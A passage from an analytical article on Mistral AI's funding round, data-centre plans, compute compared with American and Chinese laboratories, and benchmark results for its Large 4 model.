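| Borrow half the cost | 127 MW | €3 billion of debt |
| Borrow 70% of the cost | 211 MW | €7 billion of debt |
| Rent for five years | 72 MW | Mistral owns nothing at the end |
| Rent for one year | 360 MW | Mistral owns nothing at the end |

Renting for five years gives Mistral little more capacity than buying. Renting makes more sense for a single large training run, if a supplier will agree to a short contract.

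Heavy borrowing would strain Mistral's finances. At an assumed rate of 8%, interest on €7 billion of debt would be €560 million a year, about two thirds of the annual recurring revenue that Mistral forecasts for December. All these figures also assume that Mistral spends nothing from the round on staff or sales. If a third of the money went to staff and sales, the rest could buy only 42 MW outright.

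### Mistral's sites and targets

Mistral has announced three sites:

| Site | Size | Main use | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bruyères-le-Châtel, France | 44 MW | training | operating by June 2026 |
| Les Ulis, France | 10 MW | inference (answering requests) | planned for the third quarter of 2026 |
| Borlänge, Sweden | about 25 MW, estimated from its €1.2 billion budget | not stated | development through 2027 |

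Mistral's first site has an initial deployment of 18,000 Nvidia chips, according to *Mistral Brings New AI Infrastructure Online as France Expands Its AI Footprint* (2026). That is more than the loan paid for, so Mistral may have financed the rest separately. VentureBeat (2026) reports plans for sites in Les Ulis and Borlänge, although Techzine expected the second French site a year later. The Swedish site will use Vera Rubin, Nvidia's newest generation of chips.

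The three sites total about 79 MW and would cost €3.7 billion at Nvidia's price. Mistral has committed €4 billion to data centres in France and the rest of Europe, which probably covers these sites and little else. The €4 billion can't cover the whole target of 200 MW by the end of 2027, because that would leave €20 million per megawatt, less than the chips alone cost.

Mistral needs another 121 MW to reach 200 MW, which would cost about €5.7 billion. The Series D would pay for just over half of that, even if Mistral spent it on nothing else. Reaching the 2030 target of 1 gigawatt would take a further €38 billion, nearly twice the company's September valuation. Mistral could lease buildings so that a landlord pays for them, but chips make up most of the cost. The 2030 target therefore depends much more on loans and customers than on selling shares.

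### How customers help to pay for construction

A bank will usually lend more for a data centre, and at a lower interest rate, if a large company has already signed a contract for several years, because the bank can expect those payments to cover the loan. Customers may also pay part of the price in advance. Microsoft agreed to prepay 20% of its IREN contract, enough to cover about a third of the $5.8 billion IREN was spending on chips and related equipment.

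In July 2026 Microsoft made a similar commitment to Mistral. Microsoft will use part of Mistral's expanded European capacity for AI development and its own cloud services, according to their joint announcement (AAP, *Microsoft and Mistral expand strategic partnership*). *Microsoft is deepening its Mistral partnership with a multibillion-dollar AI infrastructure deal* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that Microsoft is committing billions of dollars but declined to give the amount. If the commitment is between $2 billion and $5 billion, it could rent 41 to 103 MW for five years at the IREN price, which is between a fifth and a half of Mistral's capacity target for 2027.

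Suppose Mistral builds 50 MW for Microsoft on terms like IREN's:

- construction and chips: €2.37 billion
- Microsoft's advance payment, 20% of a five-year contract worth €2.09 billion: €0.42 billion
- bank loan for 60% of the cost: €1.42 billion
- Mistral's own money: €0.53 billion

Mistral could buy only 11 MW by itself with the same €0.53 billion. But Microsoft would use the 50 MW for five years, and Mistral couldn't train models on it. The rent in this example also wouldn't quite repay the construction cost, so Mistral's profit would depend on what the building and the ageing chips earned afterwards.

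Smaller customers can commit to buying computing capacity for several years through European Compute Units, which Mistral AI introduced in August 2026. Mistral pools these commitments to support projects that none of the customers could secure alone. In return, they can use the capacity for any product on Mistral's computing platform. Mistral did not say how much the first five participants had committed to spend.

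### How much capacity is left for research?

Mistral hasn't published how it will divide its capacity between customers and research. The French Tech Journal describes a "general freakout" in August, when Mistral said its new capacity would be mainly for inference. Mistral's head of communications, Audrey Herblin-Stoop, answered on the day of the funding round that the company was not giving up on frontier models.

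Training a flagship model takes less capacity than these plans might suggest. The 3,800 chips that trained Large 4 would draw about 8 MW and made up between a fifth and a third of the chips at Bruyères-le-Châtel. According to Mistral, the same infrastructure also served the model's public preview.

Suppose outside customers take half of the 200 MW planned for 2027, and serving Mistral's own models takes half of the rest. That would leave researchers 50 MW, enough for about 25,000 chips, or more than six times the number used to train Large 4. Mistral could then train much larger models than it does now, even as a company that mostly sells capacity. But it would have to resist renting out the research share too, which would be tempting in a year when revenue fell short.

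### What the American companies spend

Anthropic's commitments for compute and infrastructure, which Ortutay rounds to $900 billion, are about 260 times Mistral's round. At the IREN price, the $70 billion due in the first 12 months would rent around 7 gigawatts for a year, 36 times Mistral's target for the end of 2027. The actual capacity could be quite different because some of the money may pay for chips and buildings that last longer than a year.

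OpenAI told investors in February 2026 that it planned to spend about $600 billion on compute by 2030. One of its sites, in Abilene, Texas, is designed for 1.2 gigawatts, which would be six times the capacity of all of Mistral's sites in 2027 and more than Mistral hopes to have in total in 2030.

Anthropic's commitments equal about 11 years of revenue at its October pace. Mistral's €4 billion equals less than five years of revenue at the pace forecast for December, so Mistral has taken on less risk for its size. That would change if it signed contracts for the full gigawatt, which would cost €47 billion, or about 55 years of revenue at the same pace.

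### Is Mistral's compute comparable to that of the Chinese laboratories?

Mensch told the Financial Times in September that the round would give Mistral compute "very comparable" to that of the Chinese laboratories. He argued that they had matched the training of OpenAI and Anthropic at a fraction of the cost, and that Mistral could now use the same strategy. The Chinese laboratories don't publish how many chips they have, so outsiders can only check the compute comparison against estimates and a few company accounts.

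The best-known estimate is for DeepSeek. In January 2025 the research firm SemiAnalysis put its stock at about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the Hopper generation. Roughly 30,000 were H20s, a weaker version that Nvidia made for China. A full-strength Hopper chip can do about 10¹⁵ calculations a second at the precision commonly used for training, an H20 about 0.15 × 10¹⁵, and one of Mistral's newer chips about 2.5 × 10¹⁵. The theoretical totals are:

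- DeepSeek, January 2025: 20,000 × 10¹⁵ + 30,000 × 0.15 × 10¹⁵ = 2.5 × 10¹⁹
- Mistral, mid-2026, with 13,000 chips: 13,000 × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ = 3.3 × 10¹⁹
- Mistral, mid-2026, with 18,000 chips: 18,000 × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ = 4.5 × 10¹⁹

Mistral's first site therefore had more raw capacity than DeepSeek is thought to have had a year and a half earlier. Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, spent about 1.6 billion yuan ($220 million) on research and development in the first half of 2025, according to its accounts, with roughly 70% of it going to computing. At the IREN price, that computing spending would have paid for the equivalent of a little over 30 MW, which is also less than Mistral's site at Bruyères-le-Châtel.

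Both figures are more than a year old, and both companies have trained several stronger models since. Mensch's claim is plausible for independent laboratories such as DeepSeek and Z.ai, but it can't be confirmed for late 2026. It is wrong for China's largest technology companies. Alibaba promised in February 2025 to invest 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) in cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, which is 15 times the size of Mistral's round. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, planned to spend about 160 billion yuan in 2026 alone.

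#### How cheap was Chinese training?

The idea that Chinese companies train models very cheaply comes largely from DeepSeek V3, released in December 2024. DeepSeek reported that the training took 2.8 million chip-hours, which would cost $5.6 million at $2 an hour. That figure covers only the final run, not salaries, failed experiments or the purchase of the chips. SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek's servers had cost about $1.6 billion.

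By the same measure, Large 4 was also cheap to train. Training on 3,800 chips for two months takes about 5.5 million chip-hours. At an assumed $4 an hour for newer chips, that would cost $22 million, less than 1% of the September round.

A standard approximation gives the number of calculations in a training run as six times the active parameters times the tokens of training text. For DeepSeek V3:

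6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = 3.3 × 10²⁴

If Mistral's chips ran at 20% to 40% of their top speed, training Large 4 took 1 to 2 × 10²⁵ calculations, three to six times as many. Mistral can afford to train such a model, but most of a laboratory's research budget goes on experiments to decide how to train the next model, and on reinforcement learning after the main run.

Mistral may not be able to save money in all the ways Chinese companies have. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude for training their own models. If the accusation is right, their progress depended partly on American spending. Mistral would risk lawsuits and lost customers if it did the same.

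### How Mistral's models score

The testing firm Artificial Analysis combines nine tests into its Intelligence Index. It released version 5 on 27 October, two days before Mistral published Large 4's weights (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Knowledge work, coding, science and general ability each count for a quarter of the score. Tests with private questions or answers make up 60% of the index, so developers can't easily train their models on those tests.

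The Mistral scores below come from Artificial Analysis' *Mistral:モデルの知能、性能、料金*, which uses version 5.0.1. The small update probably makes little difference, since the preview of Large 4 scored 25 on both versions. The setting in brackets is how much a model reasons before it answers.

| Model | Developer | Weights available on 27 October? | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | Anthropic | no | 58 | $10.04 |
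| GPT-6 Astra (max) | OpenAI | no | 57 | $6.24 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol (max) | OpenAI | no | 55 | $1.27 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | Google | no | 50 | – |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | promised by 4 November | 46 | – |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (max) | Anthropic | no | 36 | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (low) | Anthropic | no | 35 | $0.98 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 (max) | DeepSeek | yes | 32 | – |
| GLM-5.3 (max) | Z.ai | yes | 32 | – |
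| Mistral Large 4 (high) | Mistral | released 29 October | 26 | $2.06 |
| Mistral Large 4 (medium) | Mistral | released 29 October | 23 | $1.41 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | Mistral | yes | 5 | $1.04 |
| Mistral Small 4 | Mistral | yes | 4 | $0.04 |

*Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (杨, 2026) gives the date for Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all released newer models since October, so the gap with the best American model is probably larger than the table shows.

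*Le Chonk on the Scales* (Maier, 2026) ranked Large 4 tenth of 23 models in one comparison on this index and called it the strongest open-weight model from outside China. Its lead over other Western open models was very small. The preview had tied with Muse Spark Open at 25, according to Le Fil IA's *Mistral Large 4 passe de 38 à 25 points* (2026), and the final version scored one point higher. Maier's ranking also predates Amazon's release of Ergo in December.

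Large 4's cost may be a bigger problem for Mistral than its scores. Buyers often accept a weaker model because it is cheaper, but GPT-6.1 Sol scores more than twice as high as Large 4 and costs about 40% less per task. Even Claude Opus 5.5, the most expensive model in the table, beats Large 4 at half of Large 4's cost when run at low effort. A model with a low price per token can still cost more per task if it uses more tokens. When the preview came out, LeMagIT's *Open weight : Mistral Large 4 frôle les performances des grands modèles chinois* (2026) named running cost as the model's greatest weakness. Mistral has since cut the cost per task from $4.21 to $2.06 and the average time from 40 minutes to 20.

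#### Is Large 4 the best open model for coding?

Mistral calls Large 4 the best open-weight model for coding, based partly on FrontierCode 2.0, a private test from the software company Cognition. The test has 132 tasks from real open-source projects, and a model passes a task only if its code change is good enough for the project's maintainer to accept. In Mistral's chart, Large 4 scores 19.7% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scores 19.3%. But Artificial Analysis ran the test with its own software and measured 28% for the October version of DeepSeek's model and 46% for Claude Opus 5.5. The ranking of the open models therefore depends on the model version and the test setup, and a lead of 0.4 points is too small to settle it.

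On Terminal-Bench 4.0, in which models complete tasks by typing commands into a computer, Mistral reports 41% for Large 4 and 40% for GLM-5.3. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 67%, the highest of any model Artificial Analysis had measured. Large 4's lead among open models could therefore last only until Moonshot released the weights for K3.1 Pro.

Three more weeks of reinforcement learning after the preview raised Large 4's Terminal-Bench score by 13 points, but its score on the broader Coding Agent Index, which includes that test, dropped from 49.8% to 48%. Either its results on the other coding tests fell, or the measurement method changed. Large 4 is more efficient than GLM-5.3, roughly matching its score on the index while using 47% fewer tokens per task.

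Mistral also asked the data company Surge AI to have programmers compare models' answers without knowing which model wrote each one. The programmers preferred Large 4's code to GLM-5.3's in 64% of cases and to DeepSeek's in 56%, but they preferred Claude Opus 5.5's code to Large 4's in 78%. Mistral commissioned the comparison, but the results are more believable because they include a large loss to Claude.

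Cybersecurity is Large 4's strongest field. The model scored 82%, the highest of any model, on a test that involves reproducing a real security flaw and then fixing it. Maier points out that several closed models score near zero because they refuse the task, so the result is weak evidence of which model is more skilled. On the wider Cyber Index, Large 4 scored 51%, behind open models from DeepSeek (57%) and Xiaomi (56%).

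### Has the gap narrowed since 2025?

Mistral's models have improved greatly since December 2025, but there is no firm evidence that they have gained on the leaders. Large 3, released that month, scored 23 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index in March 2026, according to the testing firm's post, which OKX reproduced. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had the top score, 51, when version 4.0 of the index came out in January.

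| Index version | Mistral's flagship | Leading closed model | Difference | Mistral's score as a share of the leader's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0, early 2026 | Large 3: 23 | GPT-5.2: 51 | 28 points | 45% |
| 4.3, October 2026 | Large 4 preview: 38 | Claude Opus 5.5: 58 | 20 points | 66% |
| 5.0.1, November 2026 | Large 4 (high): 26 | Claude Opus 5.5: 58 | 32 points | 45% |

Mistral's Large 4 preview seemed closer to the leading models on Artificial Analysis's old tests than on its new ones. When the preview appeared, 商傳媒's *Artificial Analysis評測出爐 Mistral Large 4預覽版獲38分* (2026) placed it 64th of 225 models, level with OpenAI's small GPT-6 Luna and one point behind DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. In *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*, Downing (2026) listed Xiaomi, Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek as the Chinese companies with higher-scoring open models. Three weeks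 later, Artificial Analysis changed its index, and the preview's score fell from 38 to 25 while Claude Opus 5.5 stayed at 58.

Other models' scores fell along with Large 4's. Le Fil IA counted twelve open or soon-to-be-open models that lost 12 to 16 points. Their developers may have trained them, deliberately or not, on questions close to the old public ones. The new version also gives more weight to long tasks in science and software, where open models do worse for reasons unrelated to leaked questions. On one new science test, GPT-6 Astra scored 63%, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 13%, and most of the other open models under 10%.

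The first and last rows of the table use different tests, so the matching 45% is partly a coincidence. Small 4's score fell from 27 in March to 4 in November, which shows roughly how much harder the index has become. Large 3 scored below Small 4 in March, so it would probably do very badly now. Large 4's score of 26 is therefore a large improvement for Mistral in less than a year, but the American companies also improved a lot in that time.

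The overall gap between open and closed models also depends on which models count as open. Artificial Analysis put it at 12 points in October, up from 3 on the previous version of its index, but that figure counts Kimi K3.1 Pro as open before the model's weights were released. Among models that people could already download, the gap was 26 points, up from 12. Either way, the new index doesn't support Mensch's premise that Chinese laboratories have matched the American frontier.

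### Has Mistral lost the race, and does it matter?

The scores and the spending are strong evidence that Mistral has lost the race for the best general model. In July Mensch said that Mistral did "not yet own the best language models", though he added that it had constantly reduced the gap. *Mistral raises three billion and Anthropic raises 65* is by someone who builds software prototypes in a public agency and stopped using Mistral's assistant because its models no longer kept up with longer documents and more demanding code. It was written before Large 4 came out, but the programmers in Mistral's own comparison still preferred Claude's code by more than three to one.

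Catching up could also become harder, because a better coding model helps its developer write the software and run the experiments for the next model. If that effect is large, a company a year behind will lose ground even if it spends as much as the leaders, and Mistral spends far less.

Others, including Mistral's early investor Paul Murphy, think many business problems don't need the best model. A column in Le Monde Informatique conceded in June that Mistral would be the wrong bet in a race for the largest and most versatile model. But it argued that companies would eventually expect the same security, predictability and control from AI as from their other software, and that Mistral could win customers by providing them. Even the dissatisfied blogger would consider Mistral for well-defined steps such as sorting requests, summarising files and extracting data.

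There is good technical evidence that cheaper open models can do valuable work. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and office tasks that brought Anthropic its revenue. Large 4 is about as good as GLM-5.3 at coding, so it should be able to do many of them too. Smaller models have also improved. In August Willison noted that Alibaba's Qwen 3.8, with 27 billion parameters, came within one point of Chinese models with 753 billion and 1.7 trillion parameters on the index then in use. A model of Qwen's size can run on a single data-centre chip.

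Evidence from Mistral's customers is weaker, because most of it comes from companies that are also investors or partners. The shipping group CMA CGM says thousands of its employees use Mistral's technology, including in customer care. Airbus, BMW and ASML are testing AI models that predict the results of engineering simulations, so that engineers can run fewer of the slow calculations. A general index is almost no use for judging how well a model does that job, but a company like Airbus can check the predictions against simulations it has already run.

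The French state also bought a modest amount of this kind of work through a €6 million agreement with Mistral for 2026 and 2027. The agreement covers cybersecurity, fraud detection and handling large numbers of legal disputes. It isn't exclusive, so ministries can buy from other suppliers if Mistral's models aren't good enough.

But "good enough" favours Mistral only if its models are also cheaper, easier to control or better supported than the alternatives. Large 4 isn't cheaper per task than GPT-6.1 Sol, and Qwen's small models are free to download and perform far better than Small 4. Mistral's remaining advantages are its engineers, its European data centres and models that customers can adapt to their own work. Mistral can achieve much more with €3 billion in those areas than by competing to train the world's most capable model.
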